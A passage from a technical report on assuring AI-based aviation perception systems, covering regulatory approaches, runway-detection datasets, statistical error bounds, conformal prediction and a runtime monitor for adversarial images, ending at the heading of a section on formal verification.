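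*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards cannot cover. The team, mostly from GE companies, had first tried the approach on a level D example, where a failure would have minor consequences. They then chose a much harder one, a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the runway's centre line after touchdown. Neural networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points, and the flight management system and autopilot steer accordingly.

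The networks output two measurements instead of boxes, but the assurance problem is similar to that of a runway detector. The researchers assessed hazards for the whole system, the perception subsystem and the network, and turned the results into requirements. Some of these requirements apply to other equipment. As an invented example, the flight management system might have to reject an estimate that jumps five metres sideways between two images.

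This connects the network's weaknesses to the aircraft's failure conditions more directly than a list of development steps does, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed. A premise such as "the network is accurate enough in all foreseeable conditions" is open to the same questions about test data and rare errors, and someone at the authority must still judge whether the answer is good enough. Paul and colleagues assumed level A for research and did not certify anything. They acknowledge that the method needs further work, and their report does not represent FAA policy.

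The FAA's June 2026 report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* reviews verification methods, including in-flight monitoring and plans for handling failures. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The research for the report ended in September 2024, before EASA proposed its rules.

### Two routes to approval

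Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up. EASA writes general objectives and then applies them to projects, while the FAA starts with projects and expects general standards to follow. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to use existing safety processes except where these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with low-criticality functions.

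The FAA uses an issue paper to agree with an applicant on how a novel design can comply. Collins used one for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. The company submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper setting out the means of compliance.

This is encouraging for small networks, but it is a weak precedent for a detector that uses a camera. The altitude network replaces a conventional algorithm that takes more computing, so its developers should be able to check its answers against that algorithm on any input. No algorithm gives the right answer for an arbitrary photograph of the sky. At level D, the pilot can also ignore a poor recommendation.

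In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements and provide evidence. The last column of the table below gives possible equivalents for a traffic detector.

| Characteristic | Meaning | For a traffic detector, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | Overlap between predicted and labelled boxes |
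| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the ODD | What a detector meant for daylight returns at dusk |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | Share of encounters detected too late |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% upper bound on that share |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | Change in score when the image is 5% darker |
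| Data completeness | Data covering all valid inputs | Aircraft at every distance and against every background |

Here, "precision" does not mean the share of reported boxes that are correct, and "level of confidence" does not mean the detector's confidence score.

Much of this overlaps with EASA's objectives. Both authorities want frozen models, stated operating conditions, representative data and statistical performance evidence, and both start with less critical functions. A company could probably use most of its test results for both. But Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that separate approvals would raise costs enough to keep the technology off aircraft. The added cost is real, though all three authors work for companies that would pay it. They recommend joint pilot projects, mutual acceptance under the existing EU–US safety agreement, and, until then, components designed to meet whichever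 authority's requirements are stricter.

### Does a good process make a good detector?

The sharper disagreement is over ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers work rather than on the deployed model. EASA worries mainly about the schedule, because it needs the standard to support its rules under the AI Act.

The FAA's argument is reasonable, because a team can document every image and training run and still produce a detector that misses aircraft against forests. Reviewers can see mistakes in conventional software by reading its design. With a network, they can read the plans, the data and the training code, but they cannot read the function that training produced.

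Defenders of process requirements can answer that tests of the finished product can miss the same errors that went into building it. A detector that learned from hang-gliders labelled as birds would pass tests with the same wrong labels, and only a review of how people made the labels would be likely to catch the mistake. Testing alone would also take too many flight hours to show that hazardous and catastrophic failures are rare enough, so other evidence is needed too. The committee describes the draft as performance-based, and EASA's objectives include both process steps and performance tests on independent data.

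The two sides disagree more about how much a well-run process should count as evidence beyond the tests than about whether to test. For a pilot's aid at level C or D, this question may be manageable because testing can supply a good share of the evidence. At levels A and B, nearly all the evidence would have to come from the process, and nobody has shown that careful data management makes a network's rare errors as rare as those levels require.

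The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raises a more basic objection in Halldale's article. It calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track how they reach their outputs, and argues that the label "AI" should not excuse a lower level of understanding. Read strictly, this would exclude every deep neural network described here. EASA instead asks for explanations suited to their audience, technical ones for engineers and investigators and brief ones for crews, and expects additional safety measures where full insight into the model is impossible. One form of explanation is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a box. It can reveal that a detector relies on the horizon rather than the aircraft, but a sensible-looking map does not prove that the box is correct.

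## What can testing on recorded and synthetic images establish?

A test on labelled images gives an error rate for those images. To use it as evidence about flights, developers have to show that the images resemble what the camera will see in service and that there are enough of them. Runway detection is a good case to study because *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection; Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides both a large set of labelled images and the software that made it.

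### From the approach path to the image

Nobody can list every image that a runway detector should handle, so engineers start defining the ODD with the aircraft's position and attitude. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses three numbers for the position on the approach and three for the attitude. The path angles are measured at the aiming point, 300 metres beyond the threshold (the start of the runway). The ranges for these six numbers form the "generic landing approach cone". The last column gives the revised limits in LARD 2.0.

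| Parameter | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the centre line | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (150 to 5,560 m) from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m from the threshold |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | −1.8° to −5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | −3° to 3° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | ±30° beyond 4,500 m, ±15° down to 2,500 m, then ±10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
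| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° | ±24° beyond 2,500 m, then ±18.5° |

At 3 nautical miles, the original cone is about 780 metres wide and reaches from 213 to 369 metres above the runway. At the cone's near end, 150 metres short of the aiming point, an aircraft has already passed the threshold, so a forward-facing camera could not see the whole runway.

Four more conditions narrow the ODD. The runway must have the striped threshold marking that engineers call a piano, it must be fully visible, the aircraft must be inside the cone of only one runway, and the weather must be clear and the flight in daylight. Cappi and colleagues added the last condition because their image source, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Their workflow allows this restriction if the system engineers agree to it, but a manufacturer would then have to sell a landing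 aid that works only on clear days. Such an aid could still be useful, since Ducoffe and colleagues note that most landing accidents outside commercial aviation happen in good weather.

The next step is to translate these conditions into properties of the image. Geometry is easy to translate because the aircraft's position and attitude and the camera's focal length determine where the runway's corners appear. With the LARD 2.0 camera, lowering the nose by 5° moves a distant runway about 78 pixels up the image. Engineers must also translate weather into a range of brightness and contrast, and they must justify that translation.

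Cappi and colleagues also ask experts which features should matter. A runway's four-sided outline and its markings are essential, a control tower may help, and the colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference. If a heat map shows that the detector relied on the fields, the developers have found a bias to remove. Cars and road signs would indicate that the object is not a runway. But from far away, neither the cars nor the runway markings are visible, and a motorway can look much like a runway.

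Cappi and colleagues discuss four requirements for the data that follow from the image-level ODD: a suitable source, accurate labels, completeness (the images cover the whole ODD) and representativeness (each parameter also has the specified distribution).

### How LARD was made

Ducoffe and colleagues recorded the coordinates of each runway's four corners once and could then label any number of images of it automatically. A script chose aircraft positions and attitudes, Google Earth Studio rendered the views, and the software projected the corners into each image.

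The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways, about 451 per runway. The test set has 2,315 images, of which only 103 are real. The real images are hand-labelled frames from landing videos, mostly filmed inside the cockpit.

Dario and colleagues checked the position and attitude recorded for 12,212 of the training images (apparently all except those of five runways reserved for comparisons with real footage). Only 7,868, or 64%, were inside the cone. A likely reason is that the script added Gaussian noise, which has no fixed limit, to the centre of each range. If each of the six parameters stayed within its range 93% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be within range in only 65% of the images.

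Cappi and colleagues had plotted the positions in the same training set and found that they spanned the whole cone. Both findings can be true, because a plot showing images throughout the cone doesn't rule out images outside it, and this plot left out roll, pitch and yaw. For the other data properties, Cappi and colleagues assumed that the test set represented the ODD faithfully and compared the training set with it. The comparison is weak evidence because nearly all the images in both sets came from the same generator.

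Dario and colleagues removed the 4,344 outlying images before training. Such images do more harm in a test set, because they mix errors caused by the detector with errors from other sources.

### Splitting by runway

If developers shuffle all the images and set aside a fifth for testing, about 360 of the 451 views of one runway go into training and about 90 into the test. The network can then find that runway in the test images by recognising a particular hangar or patch of woodland beside it. It would score well but might still miss a runway it had never seen.

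Dario and colleagues therefore kept all images of a given runway in the same set, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. LARD 2.0 splits by airport, which is safer because two runways at one airport share much of their surroundings.

### What LARD 2.0 adds

Bougacha and colleagues started from the 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough imagery. Most of these airports have several runways, whereas the first LARD was limited to airports with one. Each view comes from up to five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. The dataset has about 110,000 images, with positions and attitudes spread evenly over the permitted ranges.

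A runway's position differs by a few metres between sources, which is enough to make a label wrong. Bougacha and colleagues therefore took an overhead image of each threshold in every source and trained a YOLO11 detector on 500 hand-labelled sets of threshold stripes to find the corners. This saves a lot of work, but a systematic error in the detector would affect both the training and test labels.

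They also discarded many of the roughly 147,000 planned images, some because the chosen position was inside a hill and others because the runway markings were missing or badly degraded. The remaining images are cleaner than those a camera would record in service, and the weather in them is still perfect.

A second label marks runways just outside the ODD, for which at least one parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. Bougacha and colleagues trained one YOLOv8 network to find only runways inside the ODD and another to find those just outside it too. The table gives average precision on airports not used to train either network.

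| Trained to find | Runways that count in the test | IoU of 0.5 | IoU of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Inside (53,610) | 96.7% | 81.2% |
| Inside the ODD | Inside and band (61,788) | 90.8% | 75.4% |
| Inside and band | Inside (53,610) | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Inside and band | Inside and band (61,788) | 96.7% | 80.5% |

The second network scores ten points lower inside the ODD, mainly because that score counts every runway it finds in the band as a false alarm. To correct for this, Bougacha and colleagues introduced an extended score that counts whichever band runways give the best result. On that score the networks are nearly equal at an IoU of 0.5 (96.5% and 96.9%), although the first found 57% of the band runways and the second 95%.

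The extended score is fair for comparing networks, but it should not count as safety evidence because it uses the most favourable answer, chosen after the fact. At 6,000 metres, a parallel runway 500 metres to the side can fall in the band. A box around that runway would count as a correct detection in the benchmark, but it could lead the crew to land on the wrong runway unless other equipment selects the right one.

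Average precision also hides false alarms. The first network returned 80,002 boxes for 61,788 labelled runways, so at least 18,000 boxes matched none of them. Some of these may be duplicates or may mark runways beyond the band. The unmatched boxes barely lower the average precision, presumably because they have lower confidence scores than the correct boxes.

### Synthetic and real pictures

A test on synthetic images measures a network's error rate on those images. The rate on real images may differ by an amount that nobody can calculate from the synthetic images alone. For example, a network that errs on 3% of rendered views could err on 10% of camera images, where the windscreen reflects the sun and haze blurs the runway's edges.

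The LARD 2.0 benchmark shows how large such differences can be even between renderers. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven YOLO11 networks: five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. The network trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain, and a network trained on either one did well on images from the other. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. This makes it more plausible that a network will work on a sixth source, such as a real camera, but all the test images came from the same five.

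The first LARD allows a more direct check because five runways appear in both the synthetic training images and the real test footage. Poor results on those runways would point to the change from synthetic to real images rather than to an unfamiliar runway. However, the dataset contains few real images. Cappi and colleagues say that using synthetic images needs a justification and a verification activity, and they leave both to future work.

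*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of recommendations for machine-learning data, is stricter. It says that data should be collected with equipment as close as possible to that used in operation, and that the system should be validated with the actual equipment. For a runway detector, that means flying the certified camera behind the certified windscreen. Synthetic images are still useful for training and for finding weaknesses, since a detector that fails on a clean rendering will probably do no better in haze.

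### What a test score proves

Suppose the images do match service conditions. Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if it contains any missed runway or false alarm. Let Xᵢ be 1 if image i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The measured error rate p̂ is the average of n such values, and p is the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p exceeds p̂ by some margin ε or more. The derivation has four steps:

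1. Each difference p − Xᵢ averages zero and varies over a range of length 1.
2. For any positive number s, p − p̂ is at least ε exactly when e^(s × sum of the differences) is at least e^(s × n × ε). A positive quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level.
3. If the images are independent, the mean of that exponential is the product of n separate means. Hoeffding proved that each is at most e^(s²/8).
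4. The probability is therefore at most e^(n × (s²/8 − s × ε)), which is smallest when s = 4ε.

Substituting that value gives

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2 × n × ε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05, so

n = ln(20) / (2 × ε²)

With ε = 0.001, this is 2.996 / 0.000002, or about 1.5 million images. A two-sided guarantee, that the true rate is within 0.001 of the measured one, takes about 1.84 million. The table shows the one-sided margin for other numbers of images.

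| Independent images | Margin above the measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 103 (the real pictures in LARD) | 12 percentage points |
| 2,212 (the synthetic test images in LARD) | 2.6 points |
| 15,000 | 1 point |
| 1.5 million | 0.1 points |

The figure of 1.5 million images is a worst case, because the inequality holds whatever the true error rate is. If a detector errs on about 1% of images, the normal approximation gives the same margin with about 27,000. At this level of precision, then, the assumptions are harder to meet than the required number of images.

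Independence is the first problem, since errors on similar images tend to come together. Statisticians estimate the number of independent images that a grouped sample is worth as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of images per runway and r is the correlation between errors on the same runway. Suppose r is 0.1. The 1,458 validation images of five runways are then worth about 49 independent ones, while LARD's 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 runways are worth about 600. Developers gain much more from new runways than from new views of old ones.

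Developers must also finalize the network before the test. If they try 100 versions on the same images and keep the best, its score is partly due to luck, and they need about 3.8 million images for the same guarantee. The inequality also doesn't apply directly to average precision, because that metric is not an average of independent right and wrong answers.

Finally, the mix of test images has to match the mix in service. LARD 2.0 spreads its views evenly over the cone, but most real approaches stay near the centre line and a 3° descent. An error rate measured on LARD 2.0 is therefore probably too high for the geometry of normal flights and too low for their weather. Developers can correct the geometry by rendering recorded flight paths, which the LARD 2.0 software accepts, but they still get an error rate per image rather than per flight hour.

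### Bounds based on the network's complexity

Hoeffding's result does not depend on the network's size, because the test images played no part in training. A network can get its training images right by memorising them, so generalisation bounds add a margin for the network's flexibility to its error on those images. With a tight bound, developers could use their training images as evidence and estimate in advance how many they need. EASA calls a generalisation guarantee a crucial characteristic of learning assurance, and the first EASA–Daedalean report classified the available bounds.

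The classic version uses the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that a network could label in every possible way if someone chose its weights freely. Leaving out a constant, the bound is

true error ≤ training error + √((d × ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of training images and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. For typical networks, d grows at least as fast as the number of weights. Take a small network with d = 2 million and the 6,410 training images that Dario and colleagues used. The margin comes to about 52, so the bound says that the error rate is at most 5,200%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take roughly 540 billion images.

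The bound is this loose because it has to cover every possible setting of the weights, including those that memorise meaningless labels. A network has the same VC dimension whether it fits true labels or random ones, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. Newer bounds use properties of the trained weights, such as their size, and can be much tighter.

### What MLEAP found

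EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to carry out a two-year study of whether such methods work on aviation tasks. The final report, *MLEAP*, came out in May 2024 and gives the contractors' views. The tasks were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. Damage detection is the closest of these to this report's subject.

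The contractors obtained precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. Some measures based on the size of the weights even gave better values for networks that generalised worse. The report recommends supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and analysis of the errors themselves. It also raises the question of how the errors are distributed when a network is 95% accurate. For a runway detector, this could mean failing on one image in twenty at every airport, or on every image at one airport in twenty.

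The MLEAP contractors reviewed more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data, but none of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of those factors. Most tools measure something related, such as how similar the images are, and an expert has to interpret the result. An objective measure would require knowing the full range and distribution of the scenes the camera will capture. Completeness also conflicts with representativeness, because a network needs many examples of rare conditions to learn them, and adding those examples makes the conditions more common in the data than in flight. The contractors propose settling this trade-off in the ODD and documenting the reasons.

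Robustness means that performance holds up when the input changes or degrades. MLEAP concludes that most of what engineers can currently verify is local. For example, they might prove that a small change in brightness does not move the box in one image, but that proof does not apply to other images. Statistical tests cover more images by sampling, though no sample can include every possible image. The report suggests that field trials and expert judgment might be enough on their own only for functions of low criticality, and it recommends combining the methods. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which announced the results, says they will support EASA's rulemaking and its work on the joint industry standard.

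## Can statistics guarantee an error bound for each output?

An error rate describes a whole set of images, but a landing system has to act on one box at a time. Conformal prediction uses labelled images to calculate a margin for every future box, so that the widened box contains the whole object at a chosen rate, such as 95%. That rate is an average, so the method does not guarantee that any particular box is right. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s. Developers can add it to a trained network of any type or size.

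### Widening each box by a measured margin

In the most common version, split conformal prediction, developers set the margin on n calibration images that the network did not see in training. They also choose α, the share of failures they will accept. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the finished detector on the calibration images and pair each true box with a predicted one.
2. Measure how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on its worst side. This distance is the image's error.
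3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. In use, move all four sides of every predicted box outwards by that distance.

Suppose a predicted box runs from pixel 400 to 460 horizontally and from 300 to 340 vertically, while the true runway runs from 397 to 462 and from 301 to 339. The runway extends 3 pixels beyond the box on the left and 2 on the right, so the error is the larger of these, 3 pixels. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.05, k is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the 950th smallest error is 6 pixels, the developers widen every future box by 6 pixels on each side.

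The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the next image in service could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. The argument is short:

1. Add the next image's error to the 999 others, which makes 1,000 errors.
2. Every order is equally likely, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties).
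3. The widened box fails only if the new error is larger than the 950th smallest calibration error. It must then be one of the 50 largest of the 1,000.
4. The probability of that is 50/1,000, or 5%.

In general,

1 − α ≤ P(true box inside widened box) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit again assumes no ties. A poor detector gets the same guarantee as a good one, but needs a larger margin.

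### Boxes that contain the whole runway

Zouzou and colleagues applied this to runways because the next stage of a landing system crops the image to the box and then locates the runway's corners. A box that cuts off part of the runway can exclude corners, and the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three corners. A box can have an IoU of 0.9 and still cut off an edge of the runway. They therefore defined conformal mean average precision (C-mAP), which counts a box as correct only if it reaches the required IoU and contains the entire runway.

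They trained small YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 networks on LARD and ran the conformal experiments on a fifth of its test images, about 460. They set α to 0.3 and calculated a separate margin for each side of the box, allowing each to fail in 7.5% of cases. The chance that at least one side fails is at most the sum of these four rates, or 30%. The margin was either a fixed number of pixels or a fixed proportion of the box's width or height.

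| Network and margin | Ordinary average precision | C-mAP | Whole runway inside box | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | 96.9% | 0.8% | – | – |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 92.7% | 56.9% | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 96.2% | 55.8% | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, none | 98.1% | 1.3% | – | – |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 95.1% | 55.8% | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 96.7% | 52.7% | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

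The scores near 1% are about what one should expect. If each side of a box is equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the runway's edge, only about one box in 16 contains the whole runway. Precision and recall are then both around 6%, and average precision is roughly their product, which is below 1%. The same calculation with 77% gives 59%, close to the measured 57%. C-mAP therefore adds little here to the simpler figure in the fourth column.

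All four versions exceeded the 70% target, probably because one bad box often fails on several sides, which makes dividing α by four too cautious. Widening the boxes also pushed some below an IoU of 0.5, which turned correct detections into false alarms. Fixed margins proportionally affect distant runways the most. YOLOv5's margins were 11.8 pixels on the left and 8.9 on the right, which would make a runway 7 pixels wide look about 28 pixels wide.

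This is a useful demonstration, but a landing aid that may cut off part of the runway in three images out of ten falls far short of what a safety case requires. The results also don't cover parallel runways, because the first version of the LARD dataset leaves them out.

A margin is also the wrong kind of output for some uses. Klushyn and colleagues feed their landing system's position estimates into a Kalman filter, which needs a calibrated covariance (the expected size of the errors and how they vary together). A 9-pixel margin that holds for 77% of boxes doesn't indicate whether the other 23% are off by 10 pixels or 300.

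### Limiting missed detections

No margin helps if the detector returns no box. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that can only fall as some setting becomes more cautious. For missed detections, the setting is the confidence threshold and the loss is the share of real objects missed in an image. Lowering the threshold returns more boxes, so it cannot increase the number of misses. Developers choose the highest threshold for which

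(total loss on the calibration images + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 stands for the next image, assuming the detector misses everything in it. With 999 images, one aircraft in each and α = 0.05, the detector may miss at most 49 aircraft. The counts in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Aircraft missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 61 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 520 |

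The developers would have to choose 0.2 from these four thresholds. The chance of missing the next aircraft is then at most 5% on average, again because the next image is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. At this threshold the detector also raises 130 false alarms, a number the guarantee does not limit.

The theorem also requires the loss to be at most α on every image at the most cautious setting. If none of the network's candidate boxes fit a distant aircraft, lowering the threshold could not recover it, and this condition would fail. The developers would have to exclude such aircraft from the requirement, for example by setting a maximum distance.

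Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) combined these steps in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. Their method sets the confidence threshold first, then calculates a margin for the boxes that pass and lists the plausible categories for each. They calibrated it on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on another 2,500. With a permitted risk of 2% for the threshold, the transformer detector DETR returned an average of 26 boxes per image.

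That 2% is weaker than it looks, because the loss counts an image as a failure when it has fewer boxes than real objects, regardless of where the boxes are. A box on a cloud can therefore make up for a missed aircraft. Position matters only in the next step, where a large margin has to compensate for misplaced boxes. In a comparison with looser limits, DETR returned 24 boxes per image, which had to be enlarged to at most 1.4 times their original width and height. YOLOv8 returned 15, which had to be enlarged to between 2.6 and 4.8 times their original width and height, depending on how strictly the loss treated partly covered objects. At 4.8 times, a box around traffic would be too large to help a pilot much.

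Precision is harder to control because it can rise or fall as the threshold drops. One remedy replaces the loss at each setting with the worst loss at any more cautious setting. Andéol and colleagues report that this generally fails for precision, since a threshold near zero lets through mostly false boxes. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that it is less wasteful to apply the same correction to the average loss than to each image's loss. But Angelopoulos and colleagues proved the guarantee for that variant only in the limit of infinitely many calibration images.

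*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, meaning that removing one calibration example hardly changes the result. This could eventually give traffic detectors a guaranteed limit on false alarms, if developers can show that their method for choosing the threshold is stable.

### What the average leaves out

The 5% in the runway example is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected, but they have only one. A margin computed from one set of 999 images will usually have a true success rate between about 93.6% and 96.3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran one of their experiments, on medical images of polyps, 1,000 times, splitting the data at random each time. At α = 10%, the share of polyp pixels missed averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Part of that spread comes from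 the test sets, which had only 781 images each.

The guarantee also holds only on average over future images, so results can still be poor in hard conditions, as they can with a calibrated score. Andéol and colleagues point out that a guarantee for every individual image is impossible without further assumptions.

Developers can calculate separate margins for groups such as near and distant runways, and the guarantee then holds within each group. Each group needs its own calibration images, and the onboard system has to determine in flight which group applies. If the groups are based on distance, a landing aid that estimates distance would need another source of distance information to select the group.

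Wrong labels count as errors too. If 60 of the 999 calibration images have labels that are 50 pixels off, the 950th smallest error is likely to be about 50 pixels, and every box in service gets that margin.

### When flight differs from calibration

Exchangeability fails if the calibration images are clear and the flight is hazy. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a correction for when only the mix of images changes. Suppose 80% of the calibration images are clear and 20% hazy, but flights are half and half. Each clear image then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hazy one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The same weighting could make LARD 2.0's evenly spread positions match real flight paths. Weighting cannot correct for night flights if the calibration set has no night images.

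For other changes, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit on how much the guarantee can weaken. The limit is the sum, over all the calibration images, of the total variation distance between the source of each image and the source of the next image in service. This distance is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any event. With 999 images and a distance of only 0.0001 for each, the permitted failure rate rises from 5% to 15%. Nobody can measure this distance for camera images, so the result is of little use for certification.

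Dario and colleagues describe a type of monitor that rejects unfamiliar images. It could keep the images that the detector processes in flight closer to the calibration images. The developers would have to pass the calibration images through the same monitor, because otherwise the filtering itself would make the two sets differ.

Video causes a separate problem, because frames from one approach are not exchangeable with frames from another. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) acknowledges this. It calculates margins for a camera-based position estimate from seven refuelling runs, keeping a random 10% of the samples from each run, 481 in total, to reduce the dependence between samples. With α = 0.1, the margins were 8 to 12 centimetres, and on one further flight they contained 716 of 790 errors, or 90.6%.

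That matches the target, but one flight cannot show how much the rate varies between flights. A cleaner solution is to treat a whole approach as one item and use its largest error. With 99 calibration approaches and α = 0.05, the 95th smallest of these errors gives a margin that holds throughout a new approach 95% of the time, provided that the approaches themselves are exchangeable. Such a margin is also closer to what a safety assessment needs. The drawback is that n is much smaller. Seven refuelling runs give n = 7, so α cannot be below 1/8, or 12.5%.

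### Guaranteeing one failure in 100,000

Conformal prediction needs k to be no larger than n, since there is no 1,000th smallest error among 999. This requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

For α = 1 in 100,000, the developers need at least 99,999 calibration images. With one fewer, the margin is infinite and the widened box covers the whole image. With 99,999, the margin is the largest error in the set, so a single road mistaken for a runway 400 pixels away would add 400 pixels to every side of every box. Separate margins for the four sides, as Zouzou and colleagues used, would raise the minimum to 399,999 images.

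LARD 2.0 has 110,000 images, but they include up to 30 views of each runway from each source, and Bougacha and colleagues reserved about half the airports for testing. That leaves roughly 490 runways. If developers used one image per runway to avoid dependence between images, the smallest possible α would be about 0.2%, and that rate would be per runway image rather than per flight hour.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a way around the minimum. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for rare extremes, to the largest calibration errors and extrapolates beyond them. In simulations with α as low as 1 in 100,000, the simple version gave margins that were too small when there were few calibration examples. More cautious versions, which use the upper end of a confidence interval, did better but were sometimes unstable. According to *Extrapolation in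 Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), the method's guarantee needs further assumptions and is only asymptotic, which means it holds as the amount of data grows without limit.

Extrapolation relies on the assumption that the very largest errors follow the same pattern as the fairly large ones, which is doubtful for a detector. A box 15 pixels off because of haze may well fit this pattern, but a box on a motorway is a different kind of mistake. A calibration set with no such mistakes gives no information about how often they will happen.

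### DEM: testing an output with altered copies

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) describes the DNN Enable Monitor, which tries to judge each output as the network produces it. It is designed for classifiers rather than detectors. It mainly targets adversarial inputs, which are images that someone has altered very slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. The method assumes that such a wrong answer will often disappear when the image changes a little more.

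For each image, DEM goes through these steps:

1. Run the network and note its category.
2. Make 1,000 copies, changing every pixel by a random amount of at most ε.
3. Run the network on each copy and count how many get the same category.
4. Accept the answer if the count is above a threshold. Otherwise flag it for a human expert.

The count estimates a quantity called probabilistic local robustness:

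P(category of altered copy = category of original)

Because categories differ in stability, Katz and colleagues choose ε and the threshold separately for each. They test every combination of the two on correctly classified images and adversarial versions of them, and keep the one with the best score. Recognising adversarial images counts for 70% of that score and accepting genuine ones for 30%.

They tested DEM with two networks on CIFAR-10. They created the adversarial images with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, with the total change to each pixel limited to 0.5%. They compared DEM with LID, a method that looks for unusual values inside the network. The table shows some of the results for one network, a ResNet.

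| Category | Genuine images accepted: DEM | LID | Adversarial images flagged: DEM | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 63% | 81% | 92% | 54% |
| Bird | 79% | 80% | 91% | 44% |
| Cat | 51% | 74% | 91% | 52% |
| Frog | 99% | 76% | 99% | 54% |

DEM flagged far more of the attacks in every category, but it usually gave more false warnings too. It flagged 37% of the correctly classified aeroplanes, which would be a lot of work for a pilot.

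A second version classifies images as genuine, adversarial or unknown, so a human needs to check only the unknown ones. For aeroplanes, the ResNet version had a precision of 88% on the images it accepted as genuine, so in a balanced mix of genuine and adversarial images, about one accepted image in eight would be an attack.

Katz and colleagues concede that their results overall do not meet aerospace standards, but they consider the best categories good enough. That second claim is hard to accept even for the frog category. A system that misses 1% of attacks could meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours only if attacks were extremely rare, and the experiment did not measure how often they occur.

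DEM's probability is the chance that a random alteration of a given size leaves the category unchanged, not the chance that the category is correct. A network that misclassifies a road as a runway could give the same answer on all 1,000 altered copies and pass. The experiment could not reveal this weakness because Katz and colleagues first removed every test image that the networks had misclassified, about 12% for one network and 16% for the other. Random pixel changes are also a poor model of haze or glare, which alter large parts of an image together.

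Sampling also limits precision. If the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 altered copies of an image, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the share of alterations that change the answer. Reducing that bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion copies of each image. Katz and colleagues analysed each sample in less than 0.003 seconds, but they used CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide. A runway detector that processes 30 to 60 images a second would need 17 to 33 seconds for 1,000 copies of one frame, unless it had much faster hardware.

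Even if all the copies agree, the random samples may have missed a harmful alteration. Only a mathematical proof that covers every alteration up to the chosen size can rule this out.

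## What can formal verification prove about a detector?

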